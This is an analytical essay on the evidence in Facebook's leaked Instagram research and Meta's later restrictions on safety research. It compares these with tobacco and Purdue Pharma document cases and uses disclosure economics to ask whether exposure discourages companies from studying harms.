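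A figure about suicide was even more misleading. The *Journal* reported that among teenagers with suicidal thoughts, 13% of British users and 6% of American users traced them to Instagram. These percentages came from another deck about teenagers' mental health, which drew partly on a survey of 2,605 British and American teenagers. Only 16 of them, or 0.6%, said they had had suicidal thoughts that started on Instagram. According to Facebook's notes, the slide left out everyone who had reported no problems and everyone who said that none of their problems began on Instagram. Leaving out the second group alone roughly doubled the percentages, so they were too high even for teenagers who had reported problems.

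Later that October WHYY reported that 13.5% of British girls in a Facebook survey had said their suicidal thoughts became more frequent after they joined Instagram, but it did not say how many girls had answered. Still, a small percentage of a huge user base can be a lot of people. If 0.6% held for all teenage users, that would be 6,000 in every million, although 16 answers are far too few to support that estimate.

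### What teenagers' opinions can and cannot show

Psychologists raised the more basic objection that teenagers can report how they feel but may not know why, which would be a problem in a survey of any size. Candice Odgers, who studies adolescence at the University of California, Irvine, and Duke University, told NPR that teenagers have heard from adults and the media that social media is bad for them, so most say yes when researchers ask whether it harms them. When researchers compare how much teenagers use their phones with separate measures of their well-being, the link mostly disappears. Her own study of 2,100 young people found a small increase in behaviour problems but no connection with several measures of psychological distress.

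Vicky Rideout, an independent researcher, called the comparison with tobacco "a useless distraction", because the evidence was far weaker and because social media, unlike cigarettes, can also do good. In her nationally representative survey, 43% of young people said social media usually made them feel better when they were depressed, stressed or anxious, and 17% said it made them feel worse. NPR disclosed that Facebook was one of its financial supporters and that its reporter's husband worked at the company, but others can check the sample sizes and study designs NPR described.

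In its notes, Facebook made similar points, sometimes harshly. It called the causal language in the one-in-three title "myopic" and said that the study could not show what Instagram did to anyone's health. According to another slide, teenagers blamed Instagram for rising anxiety and depression, and this reaction was "unprompted". The notes show that this finding came from discussions with 40 teenagers whom Facebook had recruited because of their bad experiences. The discussion guide included a question about how social media might make someone's mental health worse.

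Haugen's testimony was open to the same criticism. She told senators that only about 10% of smokers ever get cancer, so it was shocking to dismiss the idea that 20% of users might have serious mental health issues. According to one leaked slide, one in five teenagers felt worse about themselves because of Instagram. If this was her source, she treated a common bad feeling as something close to an illness. In its notes, Facebook said the figure applied only to Britain. Haugen had not worked on this research and repeatedly told the senators that they were asking about matters outside her expertise. Current Facebook employees expressed the most exasperation to Platformer on this point, saying that finding documents on a server did not qualify her to explain them.

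If self-reports can't show that Instagram harms girls, they can't show that it helps them either. Yet Raychoudhury wrote in the same post that the research did not measure causes and that it showed Instagram "helps many teens who are struggling". The good and bad answers came from the same question. The survey supports only the conclusion that many girls with body image problems believed the app made things worse, and that body image stood out from the other problems. These answers gave Facebook a good reason to run an experiment.

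### What Facebook's own researchers thought

Defenders of the coverage reply that the people who knew the research best took it seriously. *Research on Instagram and teens*, by the campaign group Fairplay, reviewed six of the leaked studies and found no misrepresentation. More evidence came out in November 2025 in *Plaintiffs’ Omnibus Opposition to Defendants’ Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025), a brief by school districts suing Meta and other platforms. Their case is separate from the claims that Meta settled with the states in August 2026. The plaintiffs selected the brief's quotations to support their case, but it cites studies that tend to be overlooked in the argument over 150 girls.

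In one of these, a survey of more than 50,000 users, 34% of teenage girls said they felt a lot of pressure or extreme pressure to look perfect on Instagram, and 48% said they often or always compared their appearance there with other people's. These answers are still opinions, and a girl who compares herself with others may not be harmed by it. But the questions were about experiences on the app itself, and the sample was far larger.

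The brief also quotes Facebook researchers' reactions to the notes the company added to their slides. One wrote that managers were "throwing us under the bus" and trying to discredit the work so thoroughly that it would be as if nobody had leaked it. Another objected to a note that called some conclusions possible "researcher speculation". An employee accepted that the company had to dispute the causal claim in public, but asked why it was so hard, internally, to take responsibility for bad experiences it could do more to limit.

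These reactions show that Facebook's staff considered the findings real and a reason to act, but the samples were still small. Even in the notes, Facebook conceded that body image and social comparison were important problems for users and that it was using the results to plan changes. The company objected most strongly to the statistics, and its staff's main complaint was that it used those objections to avoid the underlying problem.

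### Project Mercury

The same brief describes a study that avoided many of the surveys' weaknesses. In late 2019 Facebook designed an experiment, code-named Project Mercury, with the survey firm Nielsen. The researchers planned to ask randomly chosen people to stop using Facebook and Instagram for a month while a comparison group carried on as usual. They would then compare the groups' well-being, social lives, news habits and political polarisation, using surveys, app records and phone data. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average at the start, so a later difference between them is probably due to quitting. An internal document described the design as "much higher quality" than outside research.

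Facebook first ran a pilot in which people who gave up Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison, according to a September 2020 presentation. The company then stopped the project, saying that negative media coverage of Facebook had biased people's answers. Nick Clegg, its head of global affairs, asked whether media coverage could really explain the whole effect, and a colleague wrote that the study did show a causal effect on social comparison. Another employee worried that if the company withheld bad results and they later leaked, it would look like the tobacco companies.

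When the filings came out, Meta's spokesman Andy Stone said the company had dropped the study because its methods were flawed, not because of what it found. Meta also says the plaintiffs quote its documents out of context, according to TechSpot's *Meta shut down an internal study*. The objection to the method is partly fair. People in such an experiment know they have quit Facebook, and if they have read that it is bad for them, they may expect to feel better and then say they do. Random assignment can't remove this problem. But researchers can ask about people's expectations beforehand or look at outcomes that depend less on mood, and Facebook had already planned to collect data from phones. Because the company stopped the experiment, nobody could find out how much of the effect was real.

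The company also kept the result from Congress. In December 2020 senators asked in writing whether Facebook could tell if heavier use by teenage girls correlated with signs of depression or anxiety. Facebook answered no for both conditions. The plaintiffs call this a lie. Facebook could defend the answer narrowly, because the quoted pilot result was not about teenage girls, but the company left senators unaware that it had run an experiment on depression and anxiety.

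Press coverage of Project Mercury was again broader than the finding. Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried 'Causal' Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025) described a study of Facebook, while another version of the same Reuters story, in The Jakarta Post (2025), said Meta had shut down research on Facebook and Instagram after finding causal evidence of harm. The full study would have covered both apps, but the result the brief quotes is for one week without Facebook. The brief does not give the number of participants or their ages. This result is better evidence of cause than the 2019 surveys, but it is for Facebook rather than Instagram, and there is no separate result for teenagers.

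### What independent research adds

Academic studies published before the leak mostly found weak links between social media and well-being. Scientific American's *Social Media Has Not Destroyed a Generation* reports an analysis of many studies, led by Hancock, that put the overall association at 0.01, on a scale where 0.2 counts as small. However, 80% of the research in this field compared people at a single moment and could show only correlations. Such a study can miss a real effect if harmed teenagers cut back on social media, or find a false one if lonely teenagers turn to it for help.

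Experiments are more informative. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports large randomised trials run before the 2020 US election. People who gave up Facebook for the last six weeks of the campaign improved by 0.060 standard deviations on an index of their emotional state, which would move a typical person from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. The Project Mercury pilot found an effect in the same direction, so its result is harder to dismiss as a product of bad publicity, although participants in this trial also knew that they had quit. An effect this small does not fit the idea that Facebook was seriously harming most of its users.

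An average can hide harm concentrated in a few people, though. If nine users in ten felt no different after quitting and the other tenth accounted for all of the improvement, each person in that tenth would have gained 0.6 standard deviations, a large effect. Rideout's work points to a group like this, a small number of severely depressed teenagers for whom social media mattered more than it did for others, for better and for worse. She thought researchers should concentrate on them.

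Jonathan Haidt and Zachary Rausch of New York University make a much stronger claim, that social media does enough harm to adolescents to show up across the whole population. Their paper, *Social media is harming adolescents* (2026), presents seven lines of evidence on what they call the "product safety question", whether social media is reasonably safe for children and adolescents. This is a sensible question for a regulator, because a product can be unsafe for a minority without changing the average much. The population-wide claim goes further. Small average effects among users in general don't refute it, since teenagers may be more vulnerable and may suffer when their friends are on the apps even if they quit themselves. But it needs its own evidence, which the leaked slides can't provide.

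The numbers cited in 2021 were the most exaggerated part of the alarm. The suicide percentages were roughly 10 to 20 times the share of surveyed teenagers who had linked suicidal thoughts to Instagram, and the one-in-three figure applied to a troubled subgroup of unknown size. Senators who compared Instagram to cigarettes also assumed a causal effect that the surveys had not tested. People had better support for suspecting that Facebook knew more than it disclosed. Its staff believed that body image was a real problem on the app, and the company had stopped its best experiment after an unfavourable result without telling anyone outside.

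Facebook's secrecy contributed to the exaggeration. The *Journal* did not print the one-in-three slide with its article, and Facebook released the annotated deck only 15 days later, so until then readers could not check whom the figure described. Had the company published the questionnaire and all the answers in 2019, reporters would have seen the results for loneliness and sadness beside those for body image. Platformer recommended a law that would make large platforms share data with outside researchers, and warned against a single law that tried to fix every problem Haugen had raised. Requiring access to data makes sense while the size of the harm is uncertain, because it is a simple way to learn how large the harm is. Pausing development of Instagram for children was also proportionate, since Facebook could easily reverse the decision if better studies showed the risk to be small.

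## The view that exposure teaches companies to study and record less

Facebook could have learned from the leak of its Instagram research that studying harm is risky. If it had never asked girls about their bodies, Haugen would have had no findings on the subject to leak. Platformer's *Why these Facebook research scandals are different* points out that critics in 2021 had real data on the social network's effects on people because Facebook itself had produced it. On this view, managers conclude that it is safer not to do such research, which makes later dangers harder to find.

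### When silence looks guilty

In 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each offered an explanation of why a company would publish bad news that no law requires it to disclose. Suppose five companies sell similar products that do an average of $10, $20, $30, $40 and $50 of harm to each buyer, and each company knows its own figure and can prove it. If they all stay silent, buyers assume each product does $30 of harm. The $10 and $20 companies therefore publish their figures. Buyers now assume an average of $40 for the silent companies, so the $30 company publishes too, and then the $40 company. Only the $50 company stays silent, so buyers can infer its figure. If markets always worked like this, leaks would add little.

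Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that the process stops early when outsiders can't tell whether a company has tested its products. If the example also includes five companies that have never tested their products, which also do $30 of harm on average, seven companies remain silent after the $10, $20 and $30 companies publish. Buyers can't tell these seven apart, so they expect the average harm of about $34 from each. The $40 and $50 companies now gain by keeping quiet, while the untested companies lose out because buyers think slightly worse of them than they deserve.

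In that example, the companies have no choice about testing. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) lets them choose, and examines the effect of a law that makes them publish whatever they find. A company's profit is π(h) when buyers believe that its product does harm h, and m is the harm that buyers assume when a company is silent. Without a duty to publish, a test is worth the average of π(h) − π(m) over all possible results, counting every result worse than m as zero because the company can hide it. With a duty, the test is worth the average of π(h) minus the profit at average harm, so bad results count in full. Testing is always worth less to the company under the duty, and fewer companies test.

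When companies have a duty to disclose their test results, buyers learn more from each test, but companies run fewer tests. Polinsky and Shavell proved that this duty can make society better or worse off, and they found no simple rule for telling which. In their model, the problem disappears if companies must compensate every injured buyer regardless of fault, because buyers then have no reason to care about the risk.

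The threat of a leak resembles a rule requiring companies to publish some of their findings, chosen at random. A manager can't know beforehand which findings will leak, so must weigh the risk of exposure before ordering a study.

### A worked example

Suppose a study costs c and finds a harm with probability p. If it finds one, the company repairs the product early and saves S in later recalls and lawsuits. The finding leaks with probability q, and the company then loses L in sales, fines and legal costs. On average, the company gains from the study if p(S − qL) > c.

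The table uses invented numbers, in millions of dollars: c = 1, p = 0.2, S = 20, and L = 50 except in the last row.

| Situation | p(S − qL) | Does the company study? |
|---|---|---|
| Leaks are rare (q = 0.1) | 0.2 × (20 − 5) = 3 | Yes |
| Leaks are common (q = 0.4) | 0.2 × (20 − 20) = 0 | No |
| Leaks are common, but not studying brings a penalty of 2 | 0 | Yes: it loses 1 by studying and 2 by not studying |
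| The company restricts access, which halves q to 0.2 | 0.2 × (20 − 10) = 2 | Yes |
| The company publishes the finding itself (q = 1), and exposure costs only 10 | 0.2 × (20 − 10) = 2 | Yes |

The company stops studying once the chance of a leak reaches 30%. A penalty of 2 raises that limit to 50%.

A company worried about leaks can restrict access to its findings instead of doing less research, so it may keep looking for harm when a more open company would stop. Closed discussion groups may therefore have allowed research to continue, and are not in themselves evidence that it has fallen.

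The example also shows that a company's decision can be bad for everyone else, because S includes only the company's own savings. If early repair also spared users $100 million of injuries, the company would still skip the study at q = 0.4. A government can respond by requiring tests, but only those it has thought of. Polinsky and Shavell note that American bicycle makers must test brakes for a rider of 150 pounds, but need not test them for a heavier rider or test how long the brake cables last.

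The example probably overstates the chilling effect because it includes no separate cost for a company caught not looking for harm. Injured people can sue without any internal study, and a jury may be harsh on a company that chose not to know. That risk works like the penalty in the table.

### Tobacco: research in lawyers' files

Tobacco companies mostly kept studying and tried to reduce the chance that their findings would be disclosed. A Reynolds scientist's review of cancer studies, for example, stayed in lawyers' files for four decades. If a court accepts that a scientific paper is part of a confidential legal discussion, the company can use the finding without handing over the paper. Minnesota's courts rejected many such claims, but only after a long fight, and until then the claims had kept the documents secret.

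Destroying papers also lowers q, and an Australian case tested whether a company may destroy them before anyone sues. Rolah McCabe started smoking at 12 and was dying of lung cancer at 51 when she sued BAT's Australian subsidiary in 2001, according to the McCabe Centre's *The McCabe case*. The trial judge, Geoffrey Eames, found that the company had systematically destroyed relevant documents for about 15 years from the mid-1980s under what it called a document retention policy. He concluded that the company and its law firm had subverted discovery to deny her a fair trial. He struck out the company's defence and she was awarded $700,000, according to Tobacco Control Laws' *McCabe v. British American Tobacco Australia Services Limited*.

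An appeal court overturned this ruling in December 2002. It agreed that the company had failed to comply with discovery but did not think the harm to McCabe's case justified throwing out the defence. According to Tobacco Control Laws' *British American Tobacco Australia Services Ltd v. Cowell* (2002), she had not made the allegations needed to show that the company had breached a duty to keep the documents. IDM's *BAT wins appeal and right to re-trial* reports that the judges also held that Eames was not justified in finding that the law firm had devised a strategy in 1990 to destroy papers while claiming an innocent motive. They ordered a new trial. McCabe had died by the time Australia's High Court refused to hear an appeal from her side. Her case establishes that documents were missing, but not that the company broke the law by destroying them.

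A strict rule against destroying documents would have helped McCabe. It would also make each future study riskier for the company that runs it, because the findings would stay on file and could be used in a later lawsuit. Unless the law also requires companies to test, a stricter rule could lead them to run fewer studies, though courts would have a more complete record of the ones they ran.

### What Meta restricted after the leak

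On 15 September 2021, the day after the *Wall Street Journal* published its article on Instagram and teenage girls, Mark Zuckerberg emailed his top executives. He wrote that recent events had made him consider "whether we should change our approach to research and analytics around social issues". The email became public in 2026 through New Mexico's lawsuit against Meta, and The Verge's *Zuckerberg considered changing how Meta studies social issues* quotes it at length. He observed that Apple did not seem to study such problems and that this had "worked surprisingly well for them". He also thought that Facebook drew more criticism than its rivals partly because it reported more child sexual abuse material. His reasoning resembles the worked example, in which the companies that looked less hard for problems lost less.

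Some accounts of the email go further than the passages The Verge quotes. 9to5Mac's *Zuckerberg on why Meta should do less safety research* presents the email as a proposal to cut back, and *Meta questioned continuing research in light of leaks, US documents show* (Hughes and Swift, 2026) says Zuckerberg asked whether to stop research on mental health harms. In the quoted passages, he asks about changing Meta's approach and says that the company deserved praise for studying these issues.

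At least two executives who replied wanted to continue the research. Javier Olivan called it "the responsible thing to do", though he suggested limiting it to problems clearly correlated with use of the company's products. Guy Rosen, who led work on platform safety, then set out options ranging from centralising sensitive research to disbanding the teams and hiring outsiders when needed. The executives recommended centralising. In December 2021 Meta moved researchers from Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp into one unit under Raychoudhury, according to ETCentric's *Meta Reorganizes Research Team and Deploys 'Few-Shot' AI* (2021).

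Other restrictions came sooner. In October Facebook told employees that it would limit who could read internal discussion groups on subjects such as platform safety and election integrity. In a statement that appears in Fox Business' *Facebook restricts employee access to some internal discussion groups*, the company said that leaks lowered the teams' morale and effectiveness and could put employees at risk. Fox Business' *Facebook's pushback*, a republished *Journal* report, adds that only people directly involved could now read research discussions on mental health and radicalisation. Lawyers reviewed work on sensitive topics and sometimes asked researchers to cut examples of problems from internal posts. The company also conducted "reputational reviews" of new products, but these did not cover studies.

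*Meta goes into lockdown* (Heath, 2021) gives the most detailed account of how the restrictions affected researchers. Ten of the 70 talks that Meta had already approved for an internal research meeting went through a stricter second review. The company pulled two talks, one about coping with bad press as a researcher and one about fighting hate speech and bullying. It told some researchers that more managers would have to approve their projects before work began. It also drew up a list of more than 6,000 safety and integrity staff who could join the closed groups automatically. Several employees pointed out that the list would not have stopped Haugen, because she had worked in that division. One engineer warned that other teams already understood safety work poorly and would now understand it even less.

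Andrew Bosworth, a senior executive, told staff that the changes were not a response to any particular leak. He argued that browsing other teams' posts had become less useful as Meta grew from 17,000 employees at the end of 2016 to over 68,000. He also thought people would write more freely in closed groups, and that the alternative was a company where "everything is open but nobody is talking". Growth is a believable reason for some restrictions, but it doesn't explain why the company withdrew approved talks days before the meeting.

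### The dispute over research on children in virtual reality

These early reports show that Meta circulated research less widely, but evidence that it also prevented studies came later. In September 2025, six current and former researchers alleged that lawyers had screened, edited and sometimes vetoed sensitive safety research after the company came under congressional scrutiny in 2021, according to AFP's *Former Meta researchers testify company buried child safety studies* (2025). The allegations centred on the company's virtual reality headsets. *Meta suppressed children's safety research, four whistleblowers claim* (Silberling, 2025) reports that Meta allegedly changed its rules for studying sensitive topics six weeks after Haugen's leak.

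Two of the researchers answered senators' questions in writing. One of them, who worked at Meta for more than six years, states in *Questions for the Record for Jason Sattizahn* (Sattizahn, 2025) that after the leak, lawyers reviewed nearly every report he published there and edited its results. He says they told him that some studies could not go ahead because it would be "risky" for Meta to know the findings, and that he could not analyse some data in ways that might make the products look harmful.

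Savage (2025), in *Questions for the Record for Cayce Savage*, describes being the only researcher assigned to young people in virtual reality. When Meta wanted to lower the minimum age for its headsets from 13 to 10, she asked to study children under 13 for the project, but Meta's lawyers never allowed it. They also rejected research into the harms children were experiencing, so she collected evidence from public app reviews instead.

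Meta denied much of this. It said that lawyers gave advice but never edited results and could not approve or reject a study, and that the allegations rested on a few examples "stitched together to fit a predetermined and false narrative". The researchers also alleged that Meta had deleted what a family in Germany told them about sexual harm to a child under 13. Meta neither confirmed nor disputed the events, but said any such deletion would have been to comply with privacy law. Savage and Sattizahn reply that the law did not require deletion, because they had not interviewed the child or collected identifying details, and the mother had consented.

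Meta's best evidence is that it had approved almost 180 studies of safety and well-being in virtual reality since 2022, or roughly four a month, which is hard to reconcile with a general halt to research. But Savage says an approved study may never take place. Meta approved her proposal to research how to establish users' ages, then dropped it. The company said it was already developing parental controls and a birth-date check, but she says the controls had come out before the study was approved. Sattizahn says the whistleblowers ran many of the 180 studies themselves, under the restrictions they complain of.

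Savage joined the virtual reality division in January 2022, so she can describe the division's rules after the leak but can't compare them with earlier ones. Sattizahn's account is better evidence of a change because he worked at Meta before and after the leak. Both are critics of their former employer, but they also submitted documents to Congress.

### Can a company keep lawyers' advice on research secret?

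A month after the hearing, a court ruling gave the allegations some support. The District of Columbia was suing Meta over harm to teenagers, and Meta had demanded the return of four documents, claiming they contained confidential legal advice. Judge Yvonne Williams of the Superior Court of the District of Columbia read them and ruled against Meta on 23 October 2025 in the *Order Granting the District's Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege*.

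In two of the documents, which date from between November 2022 and July 2023, researchers relayed advice to remove passages showing that Meta knew teenagers were developmentally vulnerable, because government investigators could use them. A third concerned lawyers' efforts to block or redesign research on teenagers' mental health, and the fourth concerned a presentation to executives on teenagers' exposure to harmful content. Williams found probable cause to believe that Meta had used the advice to obscure its liability, which brought the documents under the exception for crime, fraud or similar misconduct. She did not decide whether Meta had done so. Meta called the discussions routine and said nobody had deleted or destroyed any findings, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Loses Bid to Block Internal Docs on Teen Mental Health* (2025).

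Two California courts then considered the same four documents and sided with Meta. *No Crime-Fraud Exception For Meta Docs In Discovery Row* (Field, 2026) reported the federal decision in January, and *An Attorney-Client Communication Advising Spoliation is Not Privileged* (Berman, 2026) explains the reasoning. The federal court agreed that advice to destroy evidence is not confidential, but it found no destruction, because the versions from before and after the lawyers' advice still existed. The researchers had discussed changes to two of the documents but did not make them, while the presentation slides did change. The court let Meta keep the advice secret but made it hand over the earlier versions so the plaintiffs could compare the texts themselves.

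In July 2026 the District's appeals court left Williams's order in place. According to MLex's *DC Court of Appeals denies Meta petition to keep documents confidential* (2026), the court would have intervened only if the record had "clearly and indisputably" ruled out her conclusion. Its decision is therefore not a strong endorsement of her reasoning.

The rulings show that Meta's lawyers suggested changes to research documents and that at least one set of slides changed. It remains unclear whether researchers were free to refuse the changes.

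Business groups argue that Williams mistook ordinary legal work for misconduct. The *Brief Amici Curiae of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (2026) says that lawyers routinely warn employees against stating a guess as the company's conclusion. It cites a guide for corporate lawyers called "Ten Steps to Avoid Creating the Internal Document from Hell". Some of this advice makes records more accurate. Facebook's title about "one in three teen girls", for example, left out a qualification that would have made it more accurate.

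The brief also quotes the Los Angeles court, which held that lawyers may give confidential advice on the direction of a company's future research, provided that nobody destroys evidence or conceals it in litigation. The ruling protects a company that gets legal advice not to run a study, but a company that runs the study has to keep the results. In the worked example, this rule makes findings more likely to become public but adds no penalty for not running the study.

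### Lawsuits may teach more than leaks

A company may limit its records even without a safety leak, as Google did. For years its chat program deleted one-to-one messages after 24 hours unless an employee turned the history on, and Google left that choice to employees even when it was supposed to be preserving evidence. In March 2023 Judge James Donato, who was hearing a case about Google's app store, found that the company had not taken reasonable steps to save the chats. He later told the jury it could infer that the missing messages would have hurt Google's case.

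Two other judges criticised Google but did not punish it. Amit Mehta, who ruled in August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, was taken aback by its efforts to avoid leaving a paper trail and said it had learned from earlier antitrust cases. Leonie Brinkema also criticised the lost chats, along with Google's misuse of attorney-client privilege, in an April 2025 ruling on advertising technology. Both judges found Google liable without needing the missing evidence. These cases concerned competition, not dangerous products, but they show that fear of discovery alone can change what employees write down.

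The timing at Meta also suggests that legal risk, more than the leak itself, led to the advice that Williams examined. The advice began in November 2022, more than a year after the leak but only weeks after the courts had grouped many lawsuits over teenagers' mental health into one federal proceeding. In their messages, the researchers mentioned the risk from lawsuits and government investigators. The leak may still have contributed indirectly, because it prompted state attorneys general to investigate Instagram.

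Facebook also held back findings before Haugen copied anything. It stopped Project Mercury in 2020, and in August 2021 it admitted shelving a report that showed its most shared link over three months was an article casting doubt on the safety of coronavirus vaccines. The Day's *Facebook keeps researching its own harms*, written in the week of the *Journal* series, lists several earlier cases and predicts that the company might now decide such research is more trouble than it is worth. Facebook was also reluctant to spend money on safety before the documents became public. Claims Journal's *Zuckerberg Turned Down 2021 Request for More Child-Safety Staff* (2024) reports that in August 2021 Zuckerberg rejected a request from his policy chief, Nick Clegg, for 45 more employees to work on child safety.

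The email of 15 September was written a day after the article and gave recent events as the reason for the change, so it is the clearest link between the leak and Meta's research policy. Together with the closed groups and the pulled talks, it is good evidence that the leak led Meta to restrict who saw its research. The evidence that the leak led Meta to do less research is weaker. In 2023 Meta and outside academics published studies of the company's role in the 2020 US election. Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) says the company had no authority to restrict the findings. But the project started before the leak, so it can't show whether Meta would have begun it afterwards.

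### What data would show a fall in research

The most useful record would be a list of every study that Meta's researchers proposed from about 2018 onwards, with its subject, whether the company approved, changed or rejected it, and whether it was completed and circulated. A count of finished studies is not enough, because a company can run many harmless ones. Researchers who expect a refusal may stop proposing studies, so anyone using the list would also need staff numbers and budgets for each subject.

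A comparison group would help separate the leak's effect from other causes. Suppose studies of sensitive topics fell from 100 a year to 60 after 2021, while studies of ordinary design questions fell from 200 to 180. Budget cuts or a hiring freeze could not easily explain the whole difference between a 40% drop and a 10% drop. The same figures from companies that had no leak but faced the same lawsuits would show how much of the difference was due to litigation. An outside expert could measure editing by comparing drafts from before and after legal review, as the plaintiffs in California can now do for a few documents.

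Only an authority with legal powers is likely to get such records. Polinsky and Shavell assume that a private auditor can't discover whether a company holds a finding, whereas a government can issue subpoenas and question people under oath. In September 2025 senators asked Zuckerberg for all of Meta's research on the safety and number of users under 13, and for its procedures for reviewing research proposals (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, *Blackburn Leads Bipartisan Colleagues in Demanding Answers from Meta*, 2025). The request did not clearly cover rejected proposals, which would be the most direct evidence of studies that Meta chose not to run.

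## The view that documents change little until courts act: the opioid industry

Authorities can use legal powers to obtain a company's records and still barely change its conduct. Purdue Pharma, the maker of the painkiller OxyContin, gave millions of internal papers to federal prosecutors and state lawyers between 2001 and 2015, while deaths from opioids, morphine-like drugs that relieve pain and can cause addiction, kept rising. On this view, damaging documents do not protect anyone while courts keep them sealed or the officials who hold them fail to use them.

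### What Purdue's papers showed

Purdue began selling OxyContin in 1996. The pills release the opioid oxycodone slowly, and Purdue marketed them as lasting 12 hours. The FDA let the company say that slow release was "believed to reduce" the drug's appeal to people who misuse opioids. The agency had no clinical trials showing this and relied on a theory that such people prefer a quicker effect. But each pill contained more of the narcotic than faster-acting rivals did, and crushing it released the whole dose at once.

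Purdue's executives testified that they learned of growing abuse only in early 2000, when a federal prosecutor in Maine raised the alarm. In 2006, prosecutors in Virginia concluded otherwise in a confidential 120-page memo. *Origins of an Epidemic* (Meier, 2018) revealed the memo's contents 12 years later. The table lists evidence from the memo and from lawsuits against the company.

| Date of the papers | Content | When the public learned of it |
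|---|---|---|
| 1997 | Sales chief Michael Friedman tells Richard Sackler, whose family owned Purdue, that he won't correct doctors' false belief that oxycodone is weaker than morphine. Sackler agrees. | 2007 without their names, 2019 with them |
| 1997–1999 | Sales staff use the words "street value", "crush" or "snort" in 117 notes on visits to doctors and other medical professionals | 2018 |
| 1998 | Purdue's chief lawyer, Howard Udell, sends seven Sacklers a memo on abuse of MS Contin, the company's older slow-release morphine | 2018 |
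| 1999 | Udell writes that the company has found references on the internet to abuse of its opioids | 2018 |
| Before 2004 | OxyContin often wears off in less than 12 hours | 2016 |
| 2012 | An internal analysis finds that stronger pills "very likely" carry a higher overdose risk | 2019 |

The memo presented the prosecutors' side of the case, and its claims never went before a jury. Purdue's lawyers argued that the executives had not known of significant abuse of OxyContin before 2000, and some of the early warnings were about MS Contin. The 1997 email is harder to defend. Sackler later testified that "weaker" had meant less frightening, and Purdue pointed out that the drug's label gave its true strength. But the company had already accepted Friedman's statement as fact in its 2007 guilty plea.

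Friedman was also wary of keeping records. In 2000 a colleague emailed him about having heard of MS Contin abuse "all the time and from everywhere". Friedman forwarded the message to Udell and asked, "You want all this chat on email?"

Doctors could learn without internal papers that people were abusing OxyContin. The prosecutor in Maine had written to every practising physician in the state, and the FDA approved a stronger warning in July 2001. The secret most likely to have harmed patients was the evidence that the drug wore off early, because it could have changed how doctors prescribed OxyContin. A patient whose pill wears off too soon may suffer pain and withdrawal until the next one, a cycle that can lead to addiction. When doctors raised the problem, Purdue's sales staff advised larger doses, which were more dangerous.

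### Judges and prosecutors who already had the evidence

In 2001, West Virginia became the first state to sue Purdue over OxyContin. In 2004, Judge Booker Stephens ruled that a jury could conclude from the company's papers that its sales pitch was false. He also sealed the papers at both sides' request. Purdue then settled for $10 million, and the papers stayed in a courthouse vault. Reuters' *How judges added to the grim toll of opioids* (2019) identifies at least 16 other judges who, without explanation, let the parties seal Purdue documents in lawsuits filed between 2001 and 2007.

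Philip Thomas, a Mississippi lawyer with more than 250 boxes of Purdue's records, asked to send 21 of the documents to the FDA. Purdue objected that they were trade secrets, and in 2010 a federal judge agreed. The company later told Reuters that it had given the agency "all or most" of them. If so, the FDA's failure to act on them mattered more than the judge's order.

The federal prosecutors in Virginia had far more material. They issued nearly 600 subpoenas, reviewed several million records and conducted almost 300 interviews. In 2006 they recommended felony charges against Friedman, Udell and the company's top medical officer, Paul Goldenheim. Four lawyers told Meier that senior Justice Department officials would not support the charges. A shorter memo from October 2006, which also recommended felony charges, became public only in August 2020 (Posner, 2020, *2006 Dept of Justice memo that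 recommended CRIMINAL charges against PURDUE PHARMA*).

The government settled for less. In May 2007 a Purdue company pleaded guilty to a felony, marketing OxyContin with intent to defraud or mislead, and the three executives pleaded guilty to misdemeanours. Together they agreed to pay $634.5 million (US Attorney's Office for the Western District of Virginia, *The Purdue Frederick Company, Inc. and Top Executives Plead Guilty to Misbranding*, 2007). The misdemeanours required no proof that the executives had known of the offence, and none of the three went to prison. John Brownlee, the chief prosecutor, told senators that grand jury rules prevented him from disclosing much of the evidence (*Testimony of The Honorable John L. Brownlee*, 2007).

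This guilty plea is a difficult case for the view that court action is what brings change. A court had convicted Purdue, and the company had publicly admitted falsely telling doctors that OxyContin was less addictive than other painkillers, yet sales passed $2 billion in 2008. The size of the penalty may help explain this. Brownlee said the company's $600 million equalled 90% of its profit on OxyContin during the period of the offence, which would have left it with 10% before legal costs. The company could also go on selling the drug.

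A former drug enforcement official told Meier that a full prosecution "would have been a turning point". A trial would at least have put the evidence before the public, but Purdue might have won. Its lawyers predicted the case would collapse in court, and Brownlee had only three prosecutors in the office that handled it.

### How the papers came out

The evidence about 12-hour dosing became public in 2016, when the *Los Angeles Times* published a report based on leaked copies of sealed records. Stephens then began releasing the originals to news organisations. Many later lawsuits against Purdue cited the newspaper or the records, so the leak helped the courts to act.

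Kentucky refused to join the 2007 settlement and sued Purdue that October. Its lawyers questioned Sackler under oath for 11 hours in August 2015, and the state settled that December for $24 million. It also agreed to destroy its copies of 17 million pages of documents, according to ProPublica's *What You Should Know About Richard Sackler's Long-Sought Deposition*. Some of the documents survived in a sealed court file in Pikeville.

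STAT, a health news organisation, asked the court in March 2016 to open the file. A judge agreed two months later, but Purdue appealed, and the dispute ended only in August 2019, when the state's highest court declined to hear it (WUKY, *Court Lets Purdue Pharma Court Records Be Made Public*, 2019). By then ProPublica had obtained Sackler's testimony from a leaker and published it with STAT. Purdue called the leak "a clear violation of the court's order". The court process took more than three years, and the leak made the testimony public about six months before it ended. The public collection from the case now contains 281 documents, according to the Opioid Industry Documents Archive's *Kentucky Opioid Litigation Documents*.

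Massachusetts had also sued, and in January 2019 Purdue asked Judge Janet Sanders to keep hundreds of passages of the state's complaint hidden, arguing that disclosure would stoke outrage. She saw no reason to delay, since some or all of the material would eventually come out. In the full complaint, the state alleges that Purdue pressed doctors to prescribe OxyContin to elderly people and veterans after promising reforms in 2007. It links the sales campaign to at least 671 fatal overdoses in Massachusetts since 2009, and says that the Sacklers received more than $4 billion from the company between 2007 and 2018. Purdue denied the allegations, which concerned the years after its first conviction, whereas the Kentucky papers mostly covered earlier marketing.

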